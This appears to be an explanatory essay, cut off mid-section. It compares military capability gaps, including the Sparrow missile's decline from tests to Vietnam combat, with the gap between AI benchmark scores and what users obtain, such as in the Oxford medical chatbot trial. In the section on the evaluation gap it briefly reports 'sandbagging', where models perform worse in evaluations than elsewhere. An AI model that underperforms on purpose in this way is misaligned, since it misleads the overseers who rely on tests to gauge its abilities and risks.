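# The military capability gap as a model for the gap between AI test scores and what users obtain

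## What a capability gap means in defence and in AI evaluation

In military affairs, a capability gap is the difference between what people expect a force or a weapon to do and what it achieves in operations. The expectation comes from plans, political promises, technical specifications and tests. AI evaluation, the practice of testing AI models to find out what they can do, has a similar problem. A model can do well on a test while its users get much less from it than the result led them to expect. A model can also do poorly on a test when it would do far better with a different prompt or better tools.

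Whether these are the same problem depends on what "capability" means, and the word has a more exact meaning in defence than in everyday speech.

### Capability as an ability in an environment

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Capability Manual* (2022) defines capability as "the power to achieve a desired operational effect in a nominated environment". The definition also requires the force to achieve the effect within a specified time and sustain it for a designated period. If a battalion can hold a road in a temperate country for two days, it does not follow that it can hold one in a desert, or for two weeks. Describing a force as "capable" is therefore incomplete without naming the effect and the environment.

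The department also lists what goes into a capability. The 2022 manual has nine "fundamental inputs". Four of them concern people and how they work together: personnel, their organisation, their collective training, and command and management. The other five are major systems, supplies, support, industry, and the facilities and training areas that a force uses. Tanks, ships and aircraft all sit under a single heading, major systems. The Australian Army Research Centre, in *Lessons in Managing the Australian Army's Capability*, adds data as a tenth input and remarks that major systems are what most people think of when they hear the word. None of the inputs, it insists, is a capability by itself. A rifle is an input. A trained section with rifles, ammunition, orders and somebody to repair the rifles is closer to a capability, and it still needs an environment and a task. (The department replaced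 the manual in 2025 with its *One Defence Capability System Manual* (2025), but the Army's own introduction for newcomers, which appeared later, keeps the 2022 definition.)

American planners use a similar checklist of seven items, known as DOTMLPF: doctrine, organization, training, materiel (equipment), leadership and education, personnel, and facilities. When planners find that a force cannot do something it needs to do, they ask, before anyone buys a new weapon, whether a change in doctrine, training or staffing would supply the missing ability, alone or together with new equipment. NATO adds interoperability, because a brigade that cannot communicate with its allies by radio is of limited use to an alliance. Norway's armed forces added information systems, as well as economy, which they included after Norwegian defence researchers concluded that investment decisions had given too little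 weight to running costs.

A weapon can meet its specification and still disappoint because the specification mostly covers the equipment, while the weapon's effect in the field also depends on all the other items in these lists. A serious shortage in one of them can cancel the benefit of the rest.

### Two meanings of "capability gap"

Defence planners usually use "capability gap" to mean an ability that a force needs and does not have. In an instruction on how to review military requirements, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015), the most senior officers of the US armed forces, cite US law, which defines a joint military requirement as "a capability necessary to fulfill a gap in a core mission area". The core mission areas at the time included deterrence, major combat operations and homeland defence.

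Australia is a current example. Its 2023 strategic review directed the army towards operations along coasts and among islands, and towards long-range strikes, but the army lacked much of the equipment for either. This is a gap in the planner's sense, because it would exist even if the army's existing weapons all performed as expected. To fill it, the government announced in July 2024 that it would speed up the building of 18 medium landing craft, and it has also ordered rocket launchers whose newest missile should reach beyond 500 kilometres.

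The gap at issue here is a subtraction:

capability gap = expected capability − delivered capability

Expected capability is what plans, promises, specifications or tests lead people to believe. Delivered capability is what the force or weapon achieves in real operations. The two meanings can come apart completely. A navy with no means of clearing sea mines has a planner's gap even if every ship it owns performs exactly as advertised. A navy with minehunters that fail in rough water may have no planner's gap on paper, because the inventory shows the need as met. The second navy is arguably in more danger, since nobody is working on the problem. *Rebuilding Defence Capability* (2026), an independent report on the Australian Department of Defence, touches both meanings within a few lines: it describes a mismatch between strategic demand and the department's ability to deliver, and it names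 "capability underperformance" beside delay and cost growth as a danger that has become more serious. (A third usage compares the forces of two rival states. It plays no part in what follows.)

The subtraction yields a number only when both terms are on the same scale, such as the share of missiles that hit or the number of troops that arrive. Often the terms do not share a scale. A politician's promise that a force will "stabilise the region", for example, has no unit, so the gap can only be described, not calculated.

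### Hill's capability-expectations gap

In 1993 the political scientist Christopher Hill published a widely cited version of the idea that a gap is the difference between what is expected and what is delivered. He applied it to diplomacy as much as to armies. The Maastricht Treaty had just raised hopes that the European Community, which was becoming the European Union, would conduct a common foreign policy. Martill and Sus (2019) recount in *Great expectations* that Hill compared what the Community already did with the roles that others had begun to assign to it. The Community already helped to stabilise western Europe and gave the West a second diplomatic voice. Outsiders now also expected it to balance the United States in place of the Soviet Union, pacify its own region and intervene in conflicts around the world.

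Hill found that the Community lacked three things it needed for those larger roles. It had no decision-making structure that could make its members act together, as a national government can. Its members were rich, but they had not pooled their wealth or set it aside for foreign policy. It also lacked instruments, the procedures and structures through which a state turns a decision into action abroad. Hill wrote that people had "talked up" the Community's capabilities until a significant gap opened.

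Looking back after three decades, Hill (2025), in *The Capability-Expectations Gap in a Time of War*, restates the original argument that such a gap can close only if capabilities rise or expectations fall. The size of a gap therefore does not measure how good the capabilities are. When Hill returned to the subject in 1998, the gap had already narrowed somewhat, without any need for the EU to improve, because its poor performance in the Balkan wars had led to disillusion.

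In 2025 Hill judged that the gap was certainly narrower than in the optimistic early days. Most member states have become realistic about decision-making, resources and instruments, although truly unified positions among the 27 remain exceptions. Martill and Sus argue that the gap narrowed between 1998 and 2013 but then widened again. In the first period, the EU created new foreign-policy offices and assembled 23 missions from 2003 to 2009, while Americans and Europeans came to expect less of it. After 2013, with Russia's annexation of Crimea and then the British vote to leave, expectations rose faster than the institutions could follow. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Hill compares the present with the early 1990s, while Martill and Sus compare 2019 with a decade of low hopes. Anyone claiming that a gap has narrowed therefore needs to give a date and specify whose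 expectations they mean.

The EU's force goals give a numerical example of a capability gap. At a 1999 summit in Helsinki, the member states set a goal of being able to deploy 60,000 troops. They never came close, according to *The EU as a Security and Military Actor in Uncertain Times*, an article on European defence. The more modest EU Battlegroups followed, two units of roughly 1,000 troops each, which the EU has never deployed despite numerous opportunities. In 2022 the member states settled on a Rapid Deployment Capacity of about 5,000, a twelfth of the Helsinki figure. Much of the original gap has therefore closed because the member states lowered their goal.

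The same article traces the Battlegroups' idleness to the rotation system. The states contributing troops when a crisis comes may not see enough of their own interests at stake to send them under EU command. On the Australian checklist, that is a fault in command and management. Personnel and major systems may be in order, and a lack of soldiers or money does not seem to be the problem. The Battlegroups delivered no capability in the sense that they were never deployed, but nobody knows how well they would have fought, which limits the case as evidence.

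### What an AI test score belongs to

AI evaluation relies mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be graduate-level science questions or bugs in real software that the model has to fix. The score is usually a percentage, and people often treat it as a property of the model, like the top speed of a car.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines capabilities more carefully, as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This is close to the Australian definition, with its nominated environment. For a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it,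 the tester chooses at least four of these conditions.

A model's test score depends partly on the prompt, the text that the tester gives the model. Bengio and colleagues cite models that became much better at adding large numbers when the prompt told them to work step by step. They also report that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information into the question, even though the model and the arithmetic stay the same.

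Another is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (often called scaffolding). In a bare chat window a model can only write a reply, but a harness with a web browser and a place to run code lets it look things up, try a solution, read the error message and try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests with one common type of harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and cautions that a custom-built harness can substantially change the same model's score on the same benchmark.

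The budget for a test also affects the score. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap how many a model may produce. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the cap is too low, the response stops before the answer appears, and the scorer records a failure on a problem the model may have been on its way to solving. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as the most direct way a test set-up can produce what looks like a lack of ability. Beyond some length, however, extra tokens bring no measurable benefit. Limits on money, elapsed time and the number of attempts are budgets in the same sense.

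The scoring rule is the least visible of the four. On many benchmarks, a program called an extractor searches the model's text for the final answer and compares it with the key. Two extractors can give different scores to identical text, for instance if one accepts "1/2" and the other only "0.5". *Inference for Reasoning Models* therefore recommends that published benchmark results include the extraction rule, the prompt, the token budget, the exact model version and the statistical uncertainty. This uncertainty can be large when a benchmark has few tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used a subset of only twelve tasks from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, so a single task moves the score by more than eight percentage points.

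Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with a test set-up that falls short in nine independent respects. If each shortfall preserves 95% of the model's performance, the result is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what the model could have shown. At 90% each, it is 39%. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification, because good tools can make up for a poor prompt and vice versa. The calculation shows how a tester could greatly underestimate a model without making any single large mistake.

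In their view, a statement about what a model can do is a statement about a test configuration unless it includes how the tester elicited the performance. Academic papers mostly omit the configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the literature from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on models with a switchable reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclose whether that mode was on. Only 18.4% of full-text papers give the date of the test, although a model can be out of date within months. Yet they estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who sees "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" cannot tell that the finding concerned one small model with no tools.

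### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between tests and use the "evaluation gap", but they use the term in slightly different senses. In the summary of their report, the gap is that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", which could mean that test results are too high or too low. In the opening of their chapter on capabilities, the gap is that test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

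The report's chapter on risk management lists causes that can make scores too high or too low. Some benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to. With multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can often find the right option through a shortcut, so its score overstates its understanding. Elsewhere, the report describes contamination, in which the test questions were already in the model's training data and the score partly reflects memory. The risk management chapter also covers "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in an evaluation than in other contexts. Researchers have observed this in experiments. According to the report, results depend so heavily on the prompt and the choice of examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a model cannot do some dangerous thing.

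One cited finding shows why no improvement in scoring would remove the problem entirely. Researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of the originals. The benchmarks may have measured what they were built to measure, but they did not include the situation in which the fault appears, which is roughly a user who wants agreement.

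The phrase has since moved into policy writing, where it usually means that tests overstate what a model can do. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's website, attributes the gap to inflated test results and to test environments that differ from the real world, and proposes better evaluation as the remedy. On that reading, the danger is that models will disappoint. The same term is therefore used for two different problems, because this reading leaves out the possibility that a test understates a model's abilities, which worries people who test for dangerous ones.

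### Three quantities: C, M and U

Three letters keep the two problems apart. Fix a set of tasks and a measure of success, say the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

- C, the capability ceiling, is the highest percentage that any method of elicitation could get from the model.
- M, the measured capability, is the percentage the model obtains in a particular evaluation, with its own prompt, harness, budget and scoring rule.
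- U is the percentage that a stated group of users obtains with the model under stated conditions.

Nobody observes C. Since C is the maximum over a set of methods that includes the tester's own set-up, M is a lower bound on C as long as the scoring is correct and the model has not seen the answers in advance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* similarly describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what simple and reproducible methods can achieve by using more computation. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) also presents this idea geometrically. Better elicitation enlarges an inner region of observed ability, and the distance to an outer boundary indicates how much remains unexplored. C also depends on what counts as elicitation. Enough further training would turn the model into a different one, so a useful statement of C includes a limit on how much training is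 allowed.

U has to be reported with its user group and conditions, because it varies with them as much as M varies with the harness. Patients using a free chatbot, a software team with a year's practice and a hostile intelligence service can all use the same model, but each group has its own U. The intelligence service's U may well be higher than M.

The distance from the ceiling to what users get splits into two parts:

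C − U = (C − M) + (M − U)

C − M is under-elicitation, the amount by which the test falls short of the model. M − U is the amount by which users fall short of the test. Both can be positive for one model at one time, and a change that shrinks one of them can enlarge the other. Suppose a model's ceiling on some set of tasks is 90%, and vary the rest:

| Situation | C | M | U | C − M | M − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
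| Hurried test, ordinary users | 90 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Careful test, same users | 90 | 80 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Careful test, users with training and better tools | 90 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the test score is close enough to U to look like an excellent forecast of use, but only because the tester and the users are getting similarly little out of the model. A safety team that relied on the score of 50 would underestimate what a determined attacker could do by up to 40 points. In the second row, the tester has done better work, and the gap between test and use has grown sevenfold without any change for the users. Anyone who tracked only M − U would conclude that things had got worse. People outside the laboratory gain only in the third row.

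U depends on the user's abilities as well as the model's. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. An expert may do better with a mediocre model than the model can do alone, which makes M − U negative. Users also seldom attempt the benchmark's tasks, and the tasks they do have are vaguer and messier. If M comes from tidy tasks and U from untidy ones, M − U mixes the effect of the people with the effect of the tasks. Only a study that gives users the benchmark's own tasks can separate the two effects.

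In the military vocabulary, U (what users obtain) is delivered capability. M (the test score) becomes expected capability when somebody reads it as a forecast of what users will get. Hill's two remedies then both apply. Users can obtain more, or readers can learn to expect less from a given score. Under-elicitation has no obvious place in Hill's scheme, because it makes the expectation too low.

Armed forces have long dealt with weapons that do worse in service than in trials. To remedy this, they developed operational testing, in which typical users attempt the mission under realistic conditions. How much of that experience carries over to AI depends on whether the causes of a weapon's shortfall, such as unrepresentative trials, undertrained crews and generous scoring, also separate M from U, and on whether anything in military experience applies to C − M.

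## The Sparrow missile in Vietnam, from test range to combat

The Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that American fighters carried over North Vietnam, is a rare case in which expected and delivered capability were measured on the same scale. The US Navy worked out that the missile succeeded 57% of the time when fresh from the factory, 23% when fleet squadrons fired it at home, and 13% in combat. The Navy also broke each figure down by stage, which shows roughly where the declines occurred.

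Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) is usually called the Ault Report after Captain Frank Ault, who led the review. It found that between June 1965 and September 1968, Navy and Air Force pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles of all types at enemy aircraft, and got about one kill for every ten firing attempts. Scarbro (2019), in *Improve F/A-18 Super Hornet Training and Readiness with More Missiles*, puts the number of engagements at nearly 360. A digitised text of the report has 560, but this is probably a scanning error, because it would mean barely one missile per engagement, and crews often fired several at one target.

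The Sparrow was the longer-range weapon of the F-4 Phantom, a fighter that both services flew. The Phantom's radar illuminated the target, and the missile steered towards the reflection. The crew needed a full radar lock before launch and had to hold it until the missile arrived. The Sparrow therefore worked only if the aircraft's missile control system, made up of its radar and computer, also worked. The other main American missile, the Sidewinder, homed on heat and needed much less help from the aircraft.

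On paper the Sparrow was a better weapon than the Air Force's early Sidewinder, with a longer range, a larger warhead and the ability to attack in any weather and from any direction, but it did worse in combat. Project CHECO's *Combat Snap*, an Air Force history from April 1974, counts 21 kills from 260 attempts with the Sparrow (8%) and 26 kills from 175 attempts with the early Sidewinder (15%).

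### The five questions

By 1968 the services had already studied their missiles several times, and some of the same recommendations kept coming back. Each study had looked at one part of the problem, such as test firings, training, or the squadrons of particular ships. Ault's orders were to examine the whole process by which the Navy acquired and used the missiles. He divided the work among five teams, each with its own question:

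1. Does industry deliver a high-quality product, built to specification?
2. Do the depots and weapons stations deliver good missiles to the aircraft carriers and forward bases?
3. Do the ships and squadrons launch an aircraft and missile that are as ready as they can be?
4. Do the aircrews understand what the system can do, and exploit it? Is the system properly designed for air combat in the first place?
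5. Does the repair programme return a good product to the fleet?

The questions range from a missile's manufacture to its repair. Together they cover most of the items on the Australian list of inputs to capability, including industry, supplies, support and training.

The review lasted three months. More than 200 people from industry, the fleet and the shore establishment met for a symposium at the Naval Missile Center in California and identified slightly more than 200 problems. Ault's team found what it called "a virtual jungle of problems", some easy to solve and others slow and expensive, rather than the few major faults it had hoped to fix for a large, immediate improvement. Between the team's first meeting and its last, the Navy fired another twelve Sparrows in combat without shooting anything down.

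### The stage table

For an attempt to succeed, the control system and the missile's guidance had to work, the rocket motor had to fire, the crew had to launch correctly, and the fuze had to detonate the warhead at the right moment. Naval Air Systems Command gives the proportion that succeeded at each stage:

| Stage | New production | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile control system | .87 | .57 | not known separately |
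| Missile | .82 | .65 | not known separately |
| Control system and missile together | .72 | .37 | .34 |
| Motor firing | .98 | .87 | .75 |
| Aircrew | .99 | .96 | .68 |
| Fuzing | .81 | .73 | .74 |
| Overall | .57 | .23 | .13 |

In combat, nobody could tell whether the control system or the missile had failed, so the two share a single figure. The overall figures are the products of the four factors above them:

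- New production: .72 × .98 × .99 × .81 = .566
- Fleet firings: .37 × .87 × .96 × .73 = .226
- Combat: .34 × .75 × .68 × .74 = .128

(The .72 is slightly more than .87 × .82, which comes to .71. The difference is small enough to be rounding.)

If the production tests set the expectation, the capability gap was 44 percentage points. The 57% corresponds to M, the test score, and the 13% to U, what users obtain. But the production tests already gave reason for concern, since more than four in ten attempts with new missiles failed. Ault's team also thought these tests were too easy, because they concentrated on the missile at the expense of the system around it and did not adequately simulate combat.

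The combat column shows that a system can do badly overall even when most of its stages usually work. The motor, the crew and the fuze each succeeded about 70% of the time or more. Combined with a weak radar and guidance stage, these rates gave an overall success rate of about one in eight.

This gives a general way to write delivered capability, as a product of stages:

delivered capability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

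Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the stages before it. The method also applies to people who consult a chatbot, because they have to describe their problem, get a sound answer and act on it.

The product can also be used to estimate how much each repair would have raised combat success. If better training alone had restored the aircrew factor from .68 to .99, its value in the production tests, combat success would have been .34 × .75 × .99 × .74, or about .19. Near-perfect crews would still have failed four times out of five because their missiles would have been just as unreliable. Restoring the motor alone gives .17, and restoring the fuze alone gives .14. Restoring the control system and missile gives the largest single gain, raising combat success to .27.

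Restoring both the crews and the control system with its missile gives .40, a gain of 27 points, although the two repairs separately gain only 6 and 14. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains because a hit depends on both the crew firing from the right place and the missile then guiding.

Subtraction cannot divide the 44 points among the stages, because the value of each repair depends on which others have already been made. Logarithms can, because they turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of .566/.128 is 1.484. The control system and missile contribute ln(.72/.34) = .750 of that, or 51%. The first column of figures below gives each stage's share, and the other two columns apply the same calculation to each half of the journey.

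| Stage | Whole fall (.57 to .13) | Production tests to fleet firings (.57 to .23) | Fleet firings to combat (.23 to .13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system and missile | 51% | 72% | 15% |
| Motor firing | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Aircrew | 25% | 3% | 61% |
| Fuzing | 6% | 11% | −2% |

On this measure, 62% of the fall had already happened in the fleet firings, with no enemy present. Most of that earlier loss was in the equipment. The control system dropped from .87 in the production tests to .57 in the fleet. The Navy could have discovered this part of the problem without going to war.

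The firings at home, however, gave almost no hint of the aircrew problem. Crews succeeded 96% of the time in those firings and 68% of the time in combat. A training target probably gave crews few of the chances for error that they had against a turning MiG, one of the Soviet-designed fighters that North Vietnam flew. Even a test with ordinary users and ordinary maintenance can miss a large loss if the task is too easy.

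### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the factors is exact if each is a proportion of the attempts that got through all the earlier stages. If analysts measured the factors on different firings, they also have to assume that the stages are independent. The columns of the Sparrow table come from three sources. The Naval Missile Center supplied the production tests, and a Navy evaluation group supplied the fleet firings. The combat figures come from Red Baron, the project behind the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia*, with the latest Navy firings added. The missiles, targets and ways of judging a failure may have differed between sources, so a shift of a point or two between columns means little. For instance, the slight apparent improvement in fuzing in combat is probably noise.

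The "what if" calculations also assume that fixing one stage leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful here. A crew that learns to wait for a better shot may give the missile an easier interception, which would raise the guidance figure too. In that case, .19 underestimates what better crews could have achieved.

Missiles fired together also did not succeed or fail independently. According to Project CHECO, Air Force crews fired Sparrows in ripples of two, three or four because a single missile seldom brought an aircraft down. If each of four missiles had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. But the real figure was presumably lower, because all four relied on the same aircraft's radar and a fault in it could make them all fail.

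Ripples also complicate the count of kills per missile. Four successful missiles against one MiG still count as one kill. This may partly explain why the table gives the Sparrow 13% while the Air Force recorded 8%. Another possible reason is that the table ends with fuzing, and an aircraft can survive a warhead that detonates on time.

The table's last limitation is that it starts at the firing attempt, so it omits crews who never found the enemy or never got into a position to shoot.

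### Why the factors fell

The control system's computer was designed for use against large bombers flying high and straight. Over North Vietnam the targets were small fighters, often low and turning hard. Project CHECO reports that near the ground, the radar operator could not pick out the target from the terrain's echoes, or the radar lock jumped from the target to the ground. One Air Force wing fired 21 Sparrows below 8,000 feet, and all of them missed.

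The rules of engagement removed much of the missile's range advantage, because crews had to identify an aircraft by eye before attacking it, and by then they were often too close to use the missile. The standard Sparrow, the AIM-7E, needed a distance of at least 3,300 feet to a target flying straight at the same speed. In terms of the Australian definition, the Navy and the Air Force were trying to obtain the missile's effect in a different environment from the one they had bought it for.

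A comparison from early 1967 gives this explanation limited support. On 2 and 6 January, Air Force Phantoms fought MiG-21s above 10,000 feet, in conditions close to those the missile was designed for. They fired 22 Sparrows and destroyed five aircraft, a rate of .23. In later fights, mostly at low level and against MiG-17s, 40 Sparrows destroyed four aircraft, or .10. The Air Force analysts called the difference significant, but with only nine kills in all, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the January fights about one time in six. The radar's known trouble near the ground is better evidence for the explanation than these two rates.

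Crews also fired from positions where the missile could not reach its target. Every missile has an envelope, the set of ranges, angles and speeds within which a launch can succeed. The Phantom's computer could not calculate the envelope properly for a low, manoeuvring target, so crews judged it by what Naval Air Systems Command calls "eyeball and intuition". When experienced fighter pilots practised on an instrumented range, about half of their simulated shots were outside the envelope. Crews had to look away from the enemy to read the displays in the cockpit. Launching also took about 5.2 seconds from radar lock, and a turning MiG could leave the envelope in that time.

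The table counts such shots under "aircrew", so readers can easily mistake .68 for a grade of the pilots. Many of these errors appeared at the aircrew stage but began with a computer and a cockpit that did not show the crew what they needed to know.

Maintenance explains much of the equipment's decline. The AWG-10, the newer of the two Phantom missile control systems, ran for only five to ten hours on average before something failed. Its built-in test was supposed to find faults, but in a study at one air station it traced them to a replaceable part only 18% of the time. Mechanics working on the system spent about half their time confirming and locating faults. The older control system had no overhaul programme until July 1968. A squadron could also list a Phantom as fit to fly when its missile control system was not working, a practice Ault's team wanted to end.

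The missiles also wore out. Unlike most air-launched missiles, they were carried on many flights without being fired, and each flight added vibration and handling. A defective guidance unit took 270 to 296 days to go to the United States for repair and come back, and about 31% of guidance units were in that pipeline at any time. Loading crews divided their attention between missiles and other weapons, and the report says that missiles handled like bombs often failed.

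The poor motor figure stems from how the Phantom launched the missile. The Sparrow originally left the aircraft along a rail, but the Phantom pushed it clear with an ejector before the motor lit. The complexity of this adaptation was the main contributor to a 25% misfire rate in combat.

Crews had little training. They had too few missiles to practise with, and some squadrons sailed for Vietnam with aircraft that had never fired one. The Navy had closed its Fleet Air Gunnery Unit in 1960 and gradually lost its expertise in fighter weapons. The squadrons also spent much of the war bombing. Scarbro calculates that from 1965 to 1968, 52% of Navy Phantom combat sorties were against ground targets and 44% were air-to-air.

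Ault's team concluded that a primary reason for the poor results was a design for high-altitude combat against bombers, but also that reliability and maintenance appeared to matter more than design. The two stages of the decline in performance suggest a way to reconcile these conclusions. Unreliable equipment accounts for most of the decline between the production tests and the fleet. The mismatch between the design and the actual fighting probably accounts for much of the further decline in combat, where it shows up mainly as aircrew error.

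### Topgun and the kill ratio

The report's many recommendations included an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, California. The Navy opened the school in March 1969, and it became famous as Topgun. Its instructors were specialists in air combat who flew aircraft chosen to behave like enemy fighters. The team also asked for instrumented practice ranges, more training missiles, regular inspections and overhauls, and a fix for the motor.

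The Navy did much better when large-scale American air operations over the north resumed in 1972. The usual evidence is its kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft destroyed for each American aircraft lost. An introduction to Topgun on HistoryNet says the ratio rose from about 2.5 to 1 early in the war to 13 to 1, and credits "Topgun training and other measures". From Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* gives 3 to 1 in 1968 and 6 to 1 in 1972. Scarbro gives a ratio as high as 15 to 1.

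The figures can differ this much because the numbers are so small. The Navy shot down 25 aircraft in 1972. The ratio is 12.5 to 1 with two losses, 8.3 to 1 with three, and 6.25 to 1 with four, so counting two more losses halves the school's apparent success.

The argument that the school worked rests on timing and on a comparison with the Air Force, which founded no such school in those years. Both services had done poorly in 1968. On 10 May 1972, the first day of the new bombing campaign, Navy crews, including several Topgun graduates, shot down eight MiGs without loss, while the Air Force shot down three and lost two. In June and July the Air Force lost more aircraft to MiGs than it destroyed.

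William Sayers, a former Air Force officer and intelligence analyst, disputes this reading in a 2018 article on HistoryNet. He argues that the main difference between the services was how much warning their crews had of an attack. Navy aircraft came in from the sea, covered by radar ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Most Air Force aircraft came overland from Thailand, where North Vietnamese controllers could see them early and guide MiGs into position behind them. Postwar analysis found that the crews of 81% of the American aircraft lost in combat were unaware of the attack or noticed it too late to defend themselves, which left them unable to use their training.

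Sayers's best evidence comes from the end of the war. In August 1972 the Air Force began operating Teaball, a control centre that combined intelligence from several sources and radioed warnings of MiGs to crews. From then on, the Air Force's dedicated fighter patrols shot down 15 aircraft and lost one. The Air Force thus matched or beat the Navy's results without a Topgun of its own.

But this figure is as fragile as the Navy's, since one more loss would have cut the ratio from 15 to 7.5. Sayers himself says that Navy crews had good warning from the beginning of the war, so warning can explain why the Navy did better than the Air Force, but not why the Navy did so much better in 1972 than before. Something else must have changed, and training is a strong candidate, along with better missiles and the enemy's choice to fight in the open on 10 May. The school probably helped, but 25 kills are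 too few to show how much.

The stage table is of limited use in settling the matter, because a kill ratio is not a missile success rate. Leaving aside kills with guns, the relation is:

kill ratio = (firing attempts × success per attempt) ÷ own losses

Restoring the aircrew factor to .99 would multiply success per attempt by about 1.5. If nothing else changed, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 would become roughly 3.6 to 1, far short of 13 to 1. Training could have raised the ratio further, because a well-trained crew also gets into more firing positions and is shot down less often, and the missile's chain of stages includes neither effect.

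The American losses used to calculate the kill ratio are also open to dispute. For the campaign of 1965 to 1968, Project CHECO reports 96 MiGs shot down for 23 American losses, a ratio of about 4 to 1. A footnote in the same history cites a signals-intelligence count of at least 42 American losses, which lowers the ratio for the same 96 kills to at most about 2.3 to 1.

A missile's success rate can rise while the ratio of enemy aircraft shot down to aircraft lost falls. By 1972 the Air Force had a "dogfight" version of the Sparrow with a shorter minimum range. In the first seven months of that year, its crews fired 149 Sparrows for 20 kills, a success rate of 13%, up from 8% in the earlier campaign. Those seven months include the weeks in June and July when the Air Force was losing more aircraft to MiGs than it shot down.

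## Untrained people using chatbots, in medicine and in the laboratory

The Sparrow's stage table has a row for the aircrew because a missile with no defects still missed if the crew fired it from the wrong position. The user of a chatbot is likewise a stage. Benchmarks usually leave this stage out because they give the model a complete question and grade its answer.

Two randomised trials tested chatbots with untrained users. In one, members of the public tried to work out what was wrong with a fictional patient, and in the other, novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory. The chatbots had excellent test scores, but in both trials the people using them did no better on the main outcome than people without them. That is disappointing for medicine but closer to good news for the laboratory, where the worry was that chatbots would help amateurs to make a virus.

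### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues titled their trial "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions". (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots.) *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 under a plainer title.

Doctors wrote the scenarios. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The participants, most of whom had no medical training, received the patient's symptoms, history and lifestyle. The researchers randomly assigned them either to one of three chatbots, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Meta's Llama, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was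 Google. Everyone then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where the patient should seek help.

The researchers also gave the same scenarios directly to the chatbots. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models on their own identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. Of the trial's 1,298 participants, those who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In the notation used earlier, M is 94.9%, U is below 34.5%, and the gap is more than 60 percentage points.

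This comparison is unusually clean because the models and the people had the same tasks. Neither messier real-life work nor gaps in the models' knowledge can explain the difference. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in *Medical chatbots* (Lumley, 2026) that the researchers chose these three models because they recognised nearly every scenario when given it directly. The 94.9% is therefore partly a result of selection and would be a poor guide to chatbots in general, but it suits the trial's purpose because almost all of the drop from that figure occurred in the conversations with users.

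Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a GP who co-authored the trial, reports that people with a chatbot were less likely to identify the correct condition than the control group, who had none. Other accounts say only that they were "no better", which is compatible with this. Delivered capability is therefore different from uplift, the term researchers use for what people achieve with the model compared with what similar people achieve without it. In this trial, U was about a third and uplift was negative.

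The two groups did about equally well at deciding where to seek help. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a republished New York Times report, adds that chatbot users chose the right course of action less than half the time, and that the chatbots had trouble telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones even when the researchers typed in the whole scenario. Better communication would therefore help less with this decision than with the diagnosis, because the chatbots' own advice on it was weaker.

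Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, objected that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health. Real patients might do better than the participants because they can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover and have more reason to read the reply carefully. They might also do worse, because the participants had a doctor's summary of the case, which someone with a bad headache at midnight would not have.

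### Where the conversations failed

A successful conversation has roughly three stages: the user tells the chatbot the relevant facts, the chatbot names the right condition, and the user picks it out of the reply and reports it. The researchers found problems at every stage.

According to the report in The Star, about half of the mistakes seemed to begin with what users typed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had left out how bad the pain was, where it was and how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

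Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's answer. Two participants had the same scenario, bleeding in the brain that causes a sudden headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a terrible headache and a neck too stiff to look down, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room.

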